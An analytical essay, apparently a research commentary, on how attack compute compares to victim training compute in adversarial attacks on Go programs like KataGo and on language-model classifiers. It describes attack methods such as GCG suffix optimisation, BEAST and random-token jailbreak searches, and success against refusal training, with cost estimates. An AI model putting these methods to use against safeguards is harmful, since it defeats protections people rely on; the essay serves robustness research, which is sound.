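Wang and colleagues report the compute used to train their strongest adversary of each kind, not the compute for the whole project. They mention earlier experiments against an older KataGo network, from a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, and a separate adversary trained against that network. Another run started from an early KataGo network and exposed a flaw introduced by the passing rule. In certain standoffs, the side that moves first loses its stones, and the rule forced KataGo to move when it should have passed. The paper doesn't report the compute for any of these runs. Including the pass adversary's compute would raise the cyclic adversary's ratio only from 14.0% to 14.1%, and the other runs would have to total about 950 GPU-days to raise it to 20% (own calculations).

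The figures also leave out the test games, some of them against a victim making ten million visits per move, which can take over an hour per move on a good home computer. They don't include people's time, which nobody recorded. The paper has eleven authors, and their listed contributions include inventing the adversary's search, proposing and programming the curriculum, managing the computer cluster and analysing the games. GPU-days don't count CPU use either, and each GPU in the later experiments by Tseng and colleagues came with 16 CPUs.

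Researchers also differ on whether to count wasted work. When Wang and colleagues later trained the adversary further to beat a retrained KataGo, they included the compute wasted because of two crashes. Tseng and colleagues adjusted their figures to remove the effect of some of their own mistakes. Their vision-transformer program took 1,247 GPU-days to train because they had set it to calculate with more precision than it needed. They reported 563 GPU-days, their estimate for the right setting. They also lowered the figure for the adversary's additional training from 711 GPU-days to 409. The ratio is 467% with the reported figures and about 235% with the compute they actually used (own calculation). The adjusted figures are better for predicting what a careful attacker would need.

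The denominator is also incomplete, because it starts with KataGo's third major run. In the first two runs, the developer learned how to train the program efficiently. The attackers used that experience without repeating the runs, since they adapted KataGo's published training code.

The attackers also didn't have to train the opponents in their curriculum, because KataGo's developers publish networks from throughout its training, including the weaker early ones. An attacker with gray-box access to only the final network would have had to train weaker opponents, find substitutes or do without. The 14% includes no compute for training or finding such opponents.

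## Recalculating the ratio after the victim has been defended

The 14% ratio is for an attack on the 2022 version of KataGo, before anyone had tried to fix its weakness. KataGo's developer began training it against the attack that December, and Tseng and colleagues built two more programs meant to resist it. All of these programs lost to newly trained adversaries. The ratios for the new attacks are harder to calculate because most of the new adversaries started from older ones and part of the victims' training was defense.

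### Training on hand-made positions

Since December 2022, KataGo has started some of its self-play training games from hand-written positions based on the cyclic adversary's strategy. The share rose from 0.08% to a few tenths of a percent as online players found other versions of the attack. The original adversary's win rate against the retrained networks fell to zero.

Wang and colleagues then trained their adversary further against a KataGo network from May 2023. This took another 1,154.9 V100 GPU-days, about half the compute of the original attack, and the new adversary won 47% of its games at 4,096 visits.

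Tseng and colleagues attacked the strongest KataGo network from the end of 2023 in two ways. To make their continuous adversary, they took the adversary that Wang and colleagues had retrained and trained it for another 1,098 GPU-days, repeatedly switching its opponent to newer KataGo networks. The continuous adversary won 91% of its games at 512 visits and 65% at 4,096. It still captured a ring of stones, but the stones inside the ring nearly always formed the same shape. The extra training may have narrowed the range of attacks that work.

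The gift adversary started from a copy of the original adversary saved after only 164 GPU-days, before it had learned the ring attack. The researchers hoped that starting this early would lead to a new attack, and it did. KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then needs to capture one back. A rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture, so a group of the adversary's stones that had looked dead survives. This adversary won 91% of its games at 512 visits.

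KataGo's developer added positions from both attacks to the training data in February 2024, and the continuous adversary's win rate against later networks dropped quickly. Tseng and colleagues then trained a third adversary against a network from May 2024. They called it the big adversary because it builds a larger ring. Like the continuous adversary, it started from the adversary that Wang and colleagues had retrained. After 293 more GPU-days of training, it won 56% of its games against a victim making 65,536 visits per move.

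### Nine rounds of attack and defense

The second defense was a simulated arms race. The researchers started with the 2022 KataGo network and the cyclic adversary that beat it. In each round, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary until its win rate stopped rising, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. KataGo played 18% of its games against the adversary and the rest against itself to preserve its general skill. They called the final victim v9 and the final adversary a9.

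With 256 visits, every version of KataGo soon won more than 95% of its games against the adversary it was training on, and it kept beating the adversaries from earlier rounds. But the next adversary always found another variant of the ring attack. The adversary a9, which no version of KataGo trained against, beat v9 in 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. The variants differ mostly in the group of stones inside the ring. KataGo had to learn to stop them one at a time, although a person who can stop one can almost certainly stop them all.

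The defenders had produced a9, so the researchers also tested how an outsider would do. They trained another adversary against v9, starting from the early 164-GPU-day copy and without access to the versions of KataGo in between. They called it the atari adversary because it leaves many of its own stones in atari, meaning that the opponent can capture them on the next move. It won 81% of its games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096.

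The defense also made KataGo slightly weaker at ordinary Go. At 4,096 visits, v9 was still superhuman but about 110 Elo points below the 2022 network. That gap corresponds to a 65% win rate for the 2022 network (own calculation), which won 66% of the games when the two played each other.

### A different kind of network

KataGo uses a convolutional neural network, which processes the board through small overlapping neighbourhoods. Its developer suggested that such a network might learn a local method for judging whether a group is safe, which might fail on large groups. A vision transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly. Tseng and colleagues trained one by self-play, growing it from 4 layers to 8 and then 16. It needs much more search than KataGo to play equally well, but at 65,536 visits it ranked ninth on a public Go server and won two of three games against professionals.

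The original cyclic adversary had never trained against the transformer, yet it won 2.5% of games when the transformer made 512 visits per move. After another 409 GPU-days of training, the adversary won 78% when the transformer made 65,536 visits. The transformer became vulnerable early in its training and did not become less vulnerable as its play improved. Convolution therefore isn't the cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that plays only against copies of itself may never explore the positions this attack creates.

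The table gives the results for all the defended programs. Each ratio divides all the compute that went into the opponent, including older models it started from, by all the compute that went into the victim.

| Victim | Opponent | Compute ratio | Opponent's win rate (victim's visits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained cyclic adversary | 13% | 47% (4,096) |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift adversary | 6% | 91% (512) |
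| KataGo, December 2023 | Continuous adversary | 13% | 91% (512), 65% (4,096), 27% (65,536) |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Big adversary | 9% | 56% (65,536) |
| v9 | a9 | 26% | 59% (4,096), 42% (65,536) |
| v9 | Atari adversary | 5% | 81% (512), 4% (4,096) |
| v9 | 2022 KataGo, an ordinary opponent | 77% | 66% (4,096) |
| Vision transformer | Retrained cyclic adversary | 467% | 78% (65,536) |

The introduction to the 2025 version of the paper reports that a9 wins 90% of its games at a ratio of 26%, but omits how much v9 searched. At the same ratio, a9 wins fewer than half its games if v9 searches deeply enough.

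### Counting the model an adversary started from

The continuous adversary's total of 4,476 GPU-days came from three stages: 2,223 for the original cyclic adversary, 1,155 for the retraining by Wang and colleagues, and 1,098 for the last stage. That total is 13% of the victim's training compute, and the last stage alone is 3.3% (own calculation).

The full total is the right numerator for an attacker who has to start from nothing. An attacker who already has the older adversary, or can download it, needs compute only for the last stage. The full total is the more cautious choice because it doesn't understate the compute used to develop the attack. However, it counts the earlier compute again for each new attack, even though the attackers could reuse the results as often as they liked.

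The a9 adversary won 66% of its games against the December 2023 network at 256 visits and 36% at 4,096, though it had never trained against that network. Training a9 took 22% as much compute as training the network (own calculation), but someone who already had a9 needed no more training compute to attack it. Other adversaries were far less reusable. The atari adversary won 4% of its games against the December 2023 network at 256 visits, and the gift adversary won none against the 2022 KataGo or the transformer, even at 4 visits.

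The compute spent on a starting model is also a poor guide to how much the model helped. One adversary started from the 2022 KataGo network, which had taken 21,681 GPU-days to train. Its win rate against that network stayed flat for 50 million training steps, by which point other runs had shown clear progress. The 164-GPU-day copy was a good enough starting point for both the gift and atari adversaries. Nobody knows whether the big adversary needed the 3,378 GPU-days that went into its starting model, so its 9% is an upper bound.

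Some of the compute in the last stages was also wasted. The gift adversary learned to drag games out until they hit the move limit, and at one point 59% of its training games ended that way. The researchers fixed this by scoring such games as heavy losses, but by then the adversary had used about half of its 1,697 GPU-days of new training. They later concluded that they could probably have skipped 420 of the adversary's 1,195 GPU-days in the fourth round of the arms race.

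People can also copy these attacks. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversaries' games and then beat the December 2023 network at 512 visits and the transformer at 65,536, without computer help during play. Pelrine used no training compute, so a ratio based only on the last stage would be zero. But Pelrine learned the attacks from adversaries that took thousands of GPU-days to train, and a ratio that counts starting models should arguably include that compute. Once people understand an attack, the compute originally used to find it has little to do with how hard it is to repeat. Pelrine could copy the gift attack only against a victim making one visit per move, and failed several times at 256 and 512.

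### Deciding how much of KataGo's training was defense

The denominator also includes compute used before the defense began. KataGo had used about 23,100 GPU-days (own calculation) when its developer began adversarial training. Tseng and colleagues put the total for the May 2024 network at 41,511 GPU-days, so 18,412 of those came after the defense began. The big adversary's last stage took 293 GPU-days, or 1.6% of that later compute.

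Nearly all of the 18,412 GPU-days went into making KataGo better at ordinary Go. Only a few tenths of a percent of its games started from attack positions. If the share was 0.3% throughout and these games took as much compute as any others, the defense used about 55 GPU-days, less than a fifth of what the last stage of the attack used.

The table combines three ways of counting the attack with three ways of counting KataGo's training. The percentages and multiples are the author's own calculations.

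| Attack compute counted | All of KataGo's training (41,511) | Training since the defense began (18,412) | Games from attack positions (about 55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All stages (3,671) | 8.8% | 20% | 66 times |
| Since the original cyclic adversary (1,448) | 3.5% | 7.9% | 26 times |
| Last stage only (293) | 0.7% | 1.6% | 5.3 times |

The ratio for the same attack on the same victim ranges from 0.7% to 6,600%. For the last stage, it exceeds 100% whenever attack positions make up less than 1.6% of KataGo's games, which has always been the case according to published estimates.

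None of the nine figures is wrong, but some are easier to defend than others. The 8.8% in the top left corner compares the compute used to produce each side's final model, and it is the only figure comparable to the original 14%. The 1.6% is useful for judging whether ordinary development with a little adversarial training stops an attacker who already has an old adversary. It doesn't show how much compute KataGo's developers would need if resisting the attack were their main aim, because they put little effort into resisting it.

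The right-hand column treats the defense as separable from the rest of the training. It also leaves out the work of writing the positions, and the adversaries and online players that inspired them.

The 41,511 figure is also somewhat uncertain. Applying the researchers' formula to the amount of data the May 2024 network was trained on gives about 38,339 GPU-days, which would raise the 9% to 9.6% and the 1.6% to 1.9% (own calculation).

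The ratio is higher for Wang and colleagues' earlier attack when calculated in the same way. KataGo had used only about 2,790 GPU-days between the start of adversarial training and the May 2023 network, so their 1,155 GPU-days of retraining were 41% as much (own calculation). A year later the corresponding figure was 1.6%. Some of the difference comes from the later attack using less compute, but KataGo's longer training would have cut the percentage to 6% even if the attack had taken 1,155 GPU-days (own calculation).

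### Why the paper has given both 19% and 8%

In the first version of their paper, from June 2024, Tseng and colleagues write that they retrained the original cyclic adversary with 19% of the compute used for the defense. The published version gives 8% in an almost identical sentence. The two figures most likely describe different attacks on different networks, so the change is probably not a correction.

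The totals in the paper reproduce both figures (own calculations):

- The first version had only the continuous adversary and the December 2023 network. The adversary had used 2,253 GPU-days since the original cyclic adversary, and KataGo had used 11,801 since the 2022 network that the original attack beat. The ratio is 19.1%.
- The later version added the big adversary and the May 2024 network. The adversary had used 1,448 GPU-days since the original cyclic adversary, and KataGo had used 18,412 since the start of adversarial training. The ratio is 7.9%.

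The starting point for the denominator also seems to have changed. Adversarial training began about 1,400 GPU-days after the 2022 network, and counting from there would have made the first version's figure 22%. Both figures include the retraining by Wang and colleagues in the numerator, even though the victim at that stage was an older network. Taking "retrained" to mean only the final stage would give 1.6% for the big adversary.

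The ratio fell from 19% to 8% partly because the newer adversary needed less retraining and partly because the victim had been through another five months of mostly ordinary training, so the fall does not measure KataGo becoming easier to attack.

### Counting the attacks inside the victim's cost

The total for v9, 28,296 GPU-days, includes the adversaries it trained against. It breaks down as follows (the author calculated the third line and the shares):

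| Part of v9's training compute | V100 GPU-days | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The 2022 KataGo network | 21,681 | 76.6% |
| Nine rounds of training KataGo to resist attacks | 282 | 1.0% |
| The original adversary and the first eight trained in the rounds | 6,332 | 22.4% |

Training the adversaries took 5,114 GPU-days over the nine rounds, including the last, which produced a9. That is 18 times the 282 GPU-days spent on KataGo. Each round of defense took 8 to 85 GPU-days, while each round of attack took 238 to 1,195.

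Including the adversaries' training in v9's training compute is reasonable, because v9 needed trained adversaries to learn from. Leaving it out would raise a9's ratio from 26% to 33% and the atari adversary's from 5% to 6.4%. It would raise the ordinary opponent's ratio from 77% to 99%, and Jones's formula for Hex would then predict an almost even match instead of a 42% win rate for that opponent (own calculations). These changes are small because the original KataGo training makes up most of the total either way.

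If we leave out the original KataGo training, it matters much more whether we count the compute used to train the defense's adversaries. The atari adversary took 1,401 GPU-days, which is about five times the 282 GPU-days of defensive training but only 21% of the 6,614 GPU-days for the defense and its adversaries together (own calculations). Both ratios are fairer measures of what the defense achieved than 5%, because the defenders used this compute only to resist attacks. The 21% is better for defenders who have to find the attacks themselves, while the multiple of five applies when someone else has already found them.

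Training for a9 started from the eighth adversary from the rounds, so the 6,332 GPU-days spent up to that point count in both the numerator and the denominator of its ratio. They make up 86% of a9's total. Its final stage took 1,005 GPU-days, or 3.6% of v9's total (own calculations). An outside attacker could have started from the eighth adversary only if the defenders had released or leaked it. The atari adversary is therefore a more realistic test of an outside attack, though it did much worse against deep search.

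In the first round, defending against a fixed adversary took less than 1% of the compute used to train that adversary (own calculation). KataGo's win rate against the original adversary at 300 visits levelled off after 14 GPU-days of training, while the adversary had taken 2,223. The next adversary took 703 GPU-days, or 238 after the paper's adjustment for a poor setting that had tripled the figure. Whoever trains last has the advantage, and a single ratio isn't enough to predict how the contest would go if both sides kept training.

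### How a cheaply trained victim pushes the ratio above 1

The original cyclic adversary's 2,223 GPU-days account for 395 percentage points of the transformer's 467%, and the retraining accounts for the other 72 (own calculation). Most of the attack compute was used before the transformer existed.

If F is the compute behind the starting model, M is the new training and C is the victim's training compute, the full ratio is:

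compute ratio = (F + M) ÷ C

F doesn't depend on how long the new victim trained, so a small enough C makes the ratio arbitrarily large. With F + M at 2,632 GPU-days, the ratio is above 1 for any victim that trained for fewer GPU-days than that. If the transformer had trained for as long as the 2022 KataGo and remained just as easy to beat, the same attack would have a ratio of 12% (own calculation). This is a guess, since nobody has trained such a network, but the transformer showed no sign of losing the weakness during its actual training.

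Tseng and colleagues trained a small convolutional program for 121 GPU-days as a comparison for the transformer. It was highly vulnerable to the adversary trained against the transformer, and the adversary needed no further training to beat it. Yet by full-cost accounting, the ratio for this attack is about 22, or 2,200% (own calculation). If the ratio measured robustness, the small program would be the most robust Go player in the study.

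For victims like these, the absolute number of GPU-days is more informative than the ratio. Attacking the transformer took 409 GPU-days of retraining, compared with 1,098 for the continuous adversary's last stage and 293 for the big adversary's. These figures can't be used to rank the victims, since the adversaries started from different models and trained to different win rates. But they suggest that the transformer was about as hard to attack as KataGo, even though the ratios are far apart (467% versus 9%).

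### How extra search changes the verdict

Giving the victim more search lowers the adversary's win rate but doesn't change the compute ratio. Tseng and colleagues define a victim's inference-compute robustness against a given adversary as the rate at which the victim's win rate rises with its inference compute. The victim's overall inference-compute robustness is the slowest such rate among the adversaries considered.

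A victim's inference-compute robustness counts as poor if it needs more search to beat the adversary than to beat a copy of itself that always makes 512 visits per move. By this test, none of the defended programs was robust against its strongest adversary, though the defended programs did fairly well against the gift and atari adversaries.

Converting the win rates to Elo puts the adversaries on one scale. The last column shows how many points the victim gained relative to the adversary, on average, each time its visits doubled. These are the author's calculations. For comparison, the usual gain in Go is an estimated 150 to 250 points per doubling.

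| Adversary | Victim's visits | Adversary's win rate | Elo gained by the victim per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari | 512 to 4,096 | 81% to 4% | 268 |
| Continuous | 512 to 4,096 | 91% to 65% | 98 |
| Continuous | 4,096 to 65,536 | 65% to 27% | 70 |
| Original cyclic, against the 2022 KataGo | 4,096 to 10 million | 97% to 72% | 39 |
| a9 | 4,096 to 65,536 | 59% to 42% | 30 |

More search is an excellent defense against the atari adversary. At 512 visits per move, v9 loses four games in five, which makes the 5% ratio alarming. At 4,096 visits, v9 wins 96% of games, so the ratio hardly matters.

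Against a9, the victim gains far less from search than it would in ordinary play. At 30 points per doubling, the victim would need about 17 more doublings beyond 65,536 visits, or roughly 100,000 times as much search, to bring a9's win rate down to 4% (own calculation). This estimate is unreliable because it extrapolates so far from two measurements, and doublings probably help less at high visit counts even in ordinary games. Still, adding search is not a practical way to stop this adversary.

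The difference probably comes from how far ahead the victim has to look. In the gift attack, the loss follows a small, fixed number of moves after the mistake, so a somewhat deeper search finds it. The adversary's results drop sharply beyond 1,024 visits. In a ring attack, the number of moves isn't fixed, so the adversary can get past a deeper search by setting the trap earlier.

An attacker doesn't always have to train against a victim that searches as deeply as the one it will face. The continuous, a9, gift and atari adversaries all trained against victims using at most 512 visits per move, but the continuous and a9 adversaries still won many games against victims using 4,096 or more. Tseng and colleagues are not sure why only these two carried over to deeper search. One possible reason is that they had more training compute. Another is that both started from adversaries that already worked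 against a victim with deep search, which may have made them less likely to learn fragile strategies.

The 512-visit results are also close to the limit that training-compute robustness sets on the adversary's own search. Tseng and colleagues estimate that about half of an adversary's 600 visits use the victim's network. On that estimate, the adversary uses about 61% as much compute per move as the victim does at 512 visits, which is within the limit. If every visit used the victim's network, the adversary would exceed the limit by about 20% (own calculations). At 65,536 visits, a9 is clearly within the limit, since the victim uses at least a hundred times as much compute per move, yet the victim still loses 42% of the games.

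## Applying the ratio to language models

Researchers can estimate both the attack compute and the training compute of a language model by counting tokens, the words and word fragments that the model reads and writes. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) divides the FLOPs used to attack a model by the FLOPs used to pretrain it, to compare models of different sizes fairly, because an attack step takes more compute on a larger model. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. The models in the study had between 7.6 million and 14 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training.

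### Why model size cancels

Howe and colleagues estimate compute using standard approximations from research on scaling laws. For a model with N parameters pretrained on D tokens, the forward pass takes about 2N FLOPs per token, because each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass takes about 4N FLOPs per token. Training uses both passes, so pretraining takes about 6ND FLOPs.

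An attack that passes k tokens forward through the victim takes 2Nk FLOPs. The ratio is then:

compute ratio = 2Nk ÷ 6ND = k ÷ 3D

The ratio is the number of tokens the attacker runs through the victim, divided by three times the number its developers trained it on. If the attack also needs backward passes, each token in them counts as two forward tokens. The number of parameters cancels out, so anyone who knows the number of training tokens, D, can estimate the ratio for a model whose size is secret.

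The victim's parameter count, N, cancels out of the ratio only if all the attack's compute is used to run the victim. If the attacker also runs h tokens through a helper model with H parameters, the ratio increases by (H ÷ N) × (h ÷ 3D), so the same helper adds less when the victim is larger (own calculation). Ehghaghi and colleagues use the same forward-pass approximation but report absolute FLOPs, where N does not cancel.

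### What one attack step costs

The main attack that Howe and colleagues used is greedy coordinate gradient, or GCG. It adds ten tokens to the end of a prompt and improves them one step at a time. In each step, one forward and one backward pass show which replacement tokens look promising, and the attack then tries 128 candidates and keeps the best. The first two passes count as three forward passes, so a step takes about 131 forward-pass equivalents. On a text of 200 tokens, k is 131 × 200 = 26,200 (own calculations):

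- For a model pretrained on 300 billion tokens, one step costs 26,200 ÷ (9 × 10^11), or about 3 × 10^-8 of pretraining.
- For a model pretrained on 10.5 trillion tokens, one step costs about 8 × 10^-10.

An attack step on a model with 7.6 million parameters takes 4 × 10^11 FLOPs, and a step on one with 11.6 billion takes about 1,500 times as much. But a step takes the same fraction of training compute for both models if they were pretrained on the same amount of text.

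The 131 passes are an overestimate if the attacker's software stores the victim's intermediate results for the part of the prompt that doesn't change. Each candidate then needs computation only for the ten tokens at the end. A step would take about 1,880 forward tokens instead of 26,200, and the ratio would fall to a fourteenth of its earlier value (own calculation). k should be the number of tokens the victim actually processes. Howe and colleagues found that putting the attack tokens at the start of the prompt made the attack require much more compute, because it interferes with reusing stored results.

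### Comparing models within and across families

Howe and colleagues studied the Pythia family of models, which were all pretrained on the same 300 billion tokens. Pretraining compute in this family is therefore proportional to the number of parameters, and the ratio for a given attack on a given text depends only on the number of attack steps. If one Pythia model fails after 10 steps and another after 20, the second has twice the ratio, whatever their sizes. Canale (2026) relies on the same proportionality in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, which reanalyzes the data that Howe and colleagues released.

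The ratio is useful for comparing models of different sizes. Larger models in the study always take more FLOPs to attack, since every pass through them takes more. Dividing by pretraining compute removes that effect, and any difference that remains comes from the number of steps.

The ratio can mislead across model families because, as in Go, the victims had different amounts of training. The researchers estimate that most models in the study's other family, Qwen2.5, were pretrained on 10.5 trillion tokens, 35 times as many as Pythia. If a Pythia model and one of these Qwen2.5 models both fail after ten steps on the same text, the Qwen2.5 model's ratio is 35 times smaller (own calculation), even though that model is no easier to attack. Multiplying a published ratio by 3D, where D is the number of training tokens, gives the number of tokens the attack used, which is a better basis for comparing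 families.

### Why these ratios don't belong beside Go's 14%

A ten-step GCG attack on a Pythia model uses about 3 × 10^-7 of the model's pretraining compute, and the attack on KataGo used 14% of KataGo's training compute. The GCG figure covers changing the model's answer to a single prompt, whereas the KataGo figure covers training an adversary that can beat KataGo repeatedly with no further training. The two ratios therefore don't show that the language model is half a million times easier to beat.

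Dividing the Go attack's compute by the number of games it took gives a fairer comparison. The cyclic adversary played about a million games in training, so each game used about 1.4 × 10^-7 of KataGo's training compute, which is close to the figure for ten steps of GCG. About 480,000 ten-step GCG attacks on 200-token texts would use 14% of a Pythia model's pretraining compute (own calculations).

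The closest counterpart to the Go adversary would be a single suffix that works on many prompts. Howe and colleagues instead ran GCG on each input separately, which they describe as a very strong attack. A hypothetical attacker who spent 500 steps on one suffix and tested every candidate on 100 prompts would use about 0.15% of the pretraining compute of a model trained on 300 billion tokens, or 0.004% for one trained on 10.5 trillion (own calculation). These percentages are thousands of times larger than the ratio for ten steps on one prompt.

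The denominators differ too. All of KataGo's training went into playing Go, whereas a Pythia model is pretrained to predict text of every kind and then briefly fine-tuned for its task. In the study, fine-tuning took three passes over 20,000 examples. If we divide by fine-tuning compute instead of pretraining compute, a ten-step attack on a text of average length has a ratio of about 0.7%, some 25,000 times higher (own calculation). Pretraining compute is the better denominator for comparing model sizes, but only a tiny part of it relates to the task under attack.

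A ratio of 1 has a special meaning in Go but not for language models. Someone who repeats Pythia's pretraining gets another language model, and doing so does not by itself make the first one fail.

### The experiments

Pythia has ten models, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Qwen2.5 has seven, from 0.5 to 72 billion, and the researchers used those up to 14 billion. Most of the experiments were on classification with two labels. To make a classifier, the researchers replaced the language model's output layer, which scores every possible next token, with a small one for the two labels, and then fine-tuned the model. They had not yet trained these classifiers to resist attacks.

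With a classifier, it is clear whether an attack worked. The attack success rate counts only the inputs that the model classified correctly beforehand, so ordinary mistakes don't count as successful attacks. The table shows the six tasks, the accuracy of the smallest and largest Pythia classifiers before any attack, and the number of GCG steps used to compare model sizes. The accuracies are the lowest for each model.

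| Task | What the model decides | Accuracy, smallest and largest Pythia | GCG steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | Whether an email is spam | 98%, 99% | 10 |
| IMDB | Whether a film review is positive | 86%, 96% | 10 |
| PasswordMatch | Whether two passwords are the same | 99.5%, 99.5% | 10 |
| WordLength | Which of two words is longer | 88%, 96% | 2 |
| Helpful | Which of two conversations is more helpful | 61%, 61% | 2 |
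| Harmless | Which of two conversations is more harmless | 59%, 69% | 2 |

The researchers chose the number of steps for each task to keep success rates away from 0% and 100%, so rates on different tasks can't be compared directly. The Helpful and Harmless classifiers were not much better than chance, which is about 50% on a balanced two-way choice, so it is not surprising that two steps were enough to change many of their answers.

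A seventh task, StrongREJECT, tests whether a model that writes text refuses harmful requests. The researchers ran it on the Qwen2.5 Instruct models, which are trained to follow instructions. An attack counted as a success if the model had refused the request before the attack and GPT-4o judged that it answered afterwards.

Besides GCG, the researchers used two attacks that don't need gradients. RandomToken adds ten random tokens to the end of the prompt and keeps drawing new ones until the model fails or the budget runs out. BEAST builds a suffix of 25 tokens one at a time. At each step it keeps seven partial suffixes, samples seven continuations of each from a small helper model, and tests the resulting 49 candidates on the victim. Howe and colleagues call BEAST a black-box attack, but by the definitions used for Go it is closer to gray-box, since the attacker needs the victim's numerical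 scores to rank the candidates.

The settings use nearly the same amount of compute, although they look very different. The step counts in the next table come from the study, and the author calculated the other figures for a 200-token text and a Pythia victim. The calculations leave out BEAST's helper model and assume that RandomToken uses its whole budget.

| Attack | Forward passes per step | Steps | Total passes | Compute ratio |
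|---|---|---|---|---|
| RandomToken | 1 | 1,280 | 1,280 | 2.8 × 10^-7 |
| GCG (Spam, IMDB, PasswordMatch) | 131 | 10 | 1,310 | 2.9 × 10^-7 |
| BEAST | 49 | 25 | 1,225 | 2.7 × 10^-7 |

On the tasks with ten GCG steps, differences in success rate between the attacks therefore mostly reflect how well each one uses its compute.

### How success rises with compute

The success rate rose smoothly with attacker compute for both model families and all three attacks. On Spam, attacks on Pythia classifiers succeeded about half the time at 10^-6 of pretraining compute, or about 34 GCG steps on a 200-token email (own calculation). A small amount of adversarial training reduced the success rate at that ratio to below 10%.

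Howe and colleagues fitted the results with a straight line on a particular pair of scales. Let s be the success rate and c the attack compute, as a fraction of pretraining or in any other unit. The odds of success are s ÷ (1 − s), and the fitted line is:

log10(s ÷ (1 − s)) = a × log10(c) + b

Raising 10 to the power of each side gives an equivalent form:

odds of success = 10^b × c^a

The formula for Hex based on Jones's results has the same form, with a equal to 1.25. Its b is zero because two players with equal compute have even odds. For the Pythia classifiers on Spam, the odds are even at a ratio of about 10^-6, so b is about 6a (own calculation).

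The curve is close to a power law at each end. When success is rare, the odds are almost the same as the success rate, so s ≈ 10^b × c^a. When success is nearly certain, the failure rate follows a power law, 1 − s ≈ 10^-b × c^-a. If the slope a is 1, doubling the compute raises a 1% success rate to about 2% and cuts a 2% failure rate to about 1%.

The slope, a, determines how much more compute an attacker needs to go from occasional to reliable success. Raising the success rate from 10% to 90% multiplies the odds by 81, so it takes 81^(1/a) times as much compute. That is 9 times as much if a is 2, 81 times if a is 1 and about 6,600 times if a is 0.5 (own calculations).

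An attacker who needs only one success and can choose from many prompts does better to spread compute across them while success is rare and a is below 1. Ten prompts with a tenth of the compute each will then yield more successes than one prompt with all of it. If a is above 1, it is better to concentrate the compute on fewer prompts (own calculation).

The power law for failures also suggests that some inputs are much harder to attack than others. Because RandomToken's attempts are independent, the failure rate would shrink by the same factor with each attempt if every input were equally hard, which is much faster than a power law. The slower decline is expected if the attack succeeds early on the easy inputs and the hard ones remain (the author's own inference). The fitted curve never reaches 100% attack success, so it can't show whether some inputs are immune to the attack.

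Dividing the attack compute by the pretraining compute changes b but not a, because dividing by a constant only shifts the line sideways. A wrong estimate of pretraining compute therefore makes a model look easier or harder to attack than it is, but leaves the slope unchanged.

### The uneven benefit of size

Larger models were only sometimes harder to attack. On IMDB, GCG succeeded almost 100% of the time against the smallest Pythia classifier and less than 20% against the largest. On WordLength, size made no apparent difference. On Spam, the attack succeeded more often against the classifier with 6.7 billion parameters than against the one with 124 million. The results for RandomToken and BEAST were similar, but larger size improved robustness even less.

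In *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?* (Gleave, 2024), a talk on an earlier version of the Pythia results, Gleave, one of the researchers, calls the overall pattern "a mess". He notes that the attack success rate on Spam fell from around 90% to 10%, but only over a thousandfold increase in model size. The odds of success fell by a factor of 81 over about ten doublings, so each doubling cut them by roughly a third on average (own calculation). Doubling model size also doubles the compute needed to pretrain on the same data, so defending by increasing size takes a lot of compute even on a task where it helps.

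Size had less effect on robustness in Qwen2.5. Larger models were somewhat more robust on IMDB and Harmless, but not on Spam, and the results for Helpful were unclear. One reason for the weaker effect is the narrower range of model sizes. Howe and colleagues also suspect that the pretraining data played a part. Larger models generated much of it, and small models may have picked up some robustness from that text.

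StrongREJECT was the exception, because the success rate fell steadily as the Qwen2.5 models got larger. The researchers think this is because the Instruct models had already received safety training. Before any attack, the smallest model's accuracy on this task was only 56%, compared with 98% for the largest, so the smallest model's success rate is based on fewer requests.

The effect of model size on the slope also depends on both the task and the attack, so a result for one combination does not reliably predict the result for another. A shallower slope means the attacker gains less from each increase in compute. Against GCG, larger Pythia models generally had shallower slopes on Spam, IMDB, Helpful and Harmless, but size made little difference on PasswordMatch or WordLength. Against RandomToken, larger models had shallower slopes on PasswordMatch and steeper ones on WordLength. Against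 BEAST, larger models in both families had steeper slopes on Spam and shallower ones on Harmless.

### How well the pretraining compute is known

A bug in the researchers' code sometimes undercounted FLOPs when an evaluation ran on several GPUs. It affected only the largest Pythia model, which has 11.6 billion parameters. They corrected its results on Spam by scaling up the attack compute so that the same number of steps used the same fraction of pretraining compute as for the other models. This is reasonable because k ÷ 3D does not depend on model size, but it means the ratios for this model come from the formula rather than an independent measurement.

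The formula also assumes that N is the same in the attack and in pretraining, which isn't quite true of the classifiers. Replacing the output layer reduced the smallest Pythia model from 14 million parameters to 7.6 million, but the largest only from about 12 billion to 11.6 billion. The researchers appear to use the smaller count for both the attack and pretraining, since they treat equal numbers of steps as equal fractions of pretraining. Using the original size for pretraining would cut the smallest model's ratios by almost half and the largest model's by about 3% (own calculation). The choice of parameter count could therefore explain part of any difference between the smallest and largest models.

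The number of pretraining tokens for each Qwen2.5 model is a guess, because the developers gave a total of 18 trillion but no figures for each size. Howe and colleagues estimated those figures from the previous generation, Qwen2, whose smallest model was trained on 12 trillion tokens and the larger ones on 7 trillion. Keeping the same proportions gives 18 trillion for the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 10.5 trillion for the rest. If the larger models were trained on all 18 trillion, their true ratios are about 42% lower than reported.

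The guessed token counts also affect comparisons within the Qwen2.5 family. If the smallest model and a larger one both failed after the same number of steps on the same text, the smallest would have a ratio 1.7 times lower and would look easier to attack, only because of the assumed token counts (own calculation). Canale adds that the Qwen2.5 models differ in architecture and pretraining settings as well as size, so Pythia gives the cleaner comparison.

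The 6ND estimate covers only pretraining. It leaves out the several later stages of training that the Qwen2.5 Instruct models went through, and the compute that larger models used to write some of the pretraining text. Including either would lower the ratio. Fine-tuning the Pythia classifiers matters much less because, at 200 tokens per example, it took about 0.004% as much compute as pretraining (own calculation).

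Most of these errors are smaller than a factor of two, on charts where attack compute varies by several powers of ten. Misreading what the numerator covers can cause a much larger error. The researchers' code adds up the compute for attacking a whole set of test inputs, and they then divide by the number of inputs to get the compute per prompt. With 500 inputs, mistaking the total for the compute used in one attack would make the ratio 500 times too high.

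## Measuring who gains when attacker and defender both spend more

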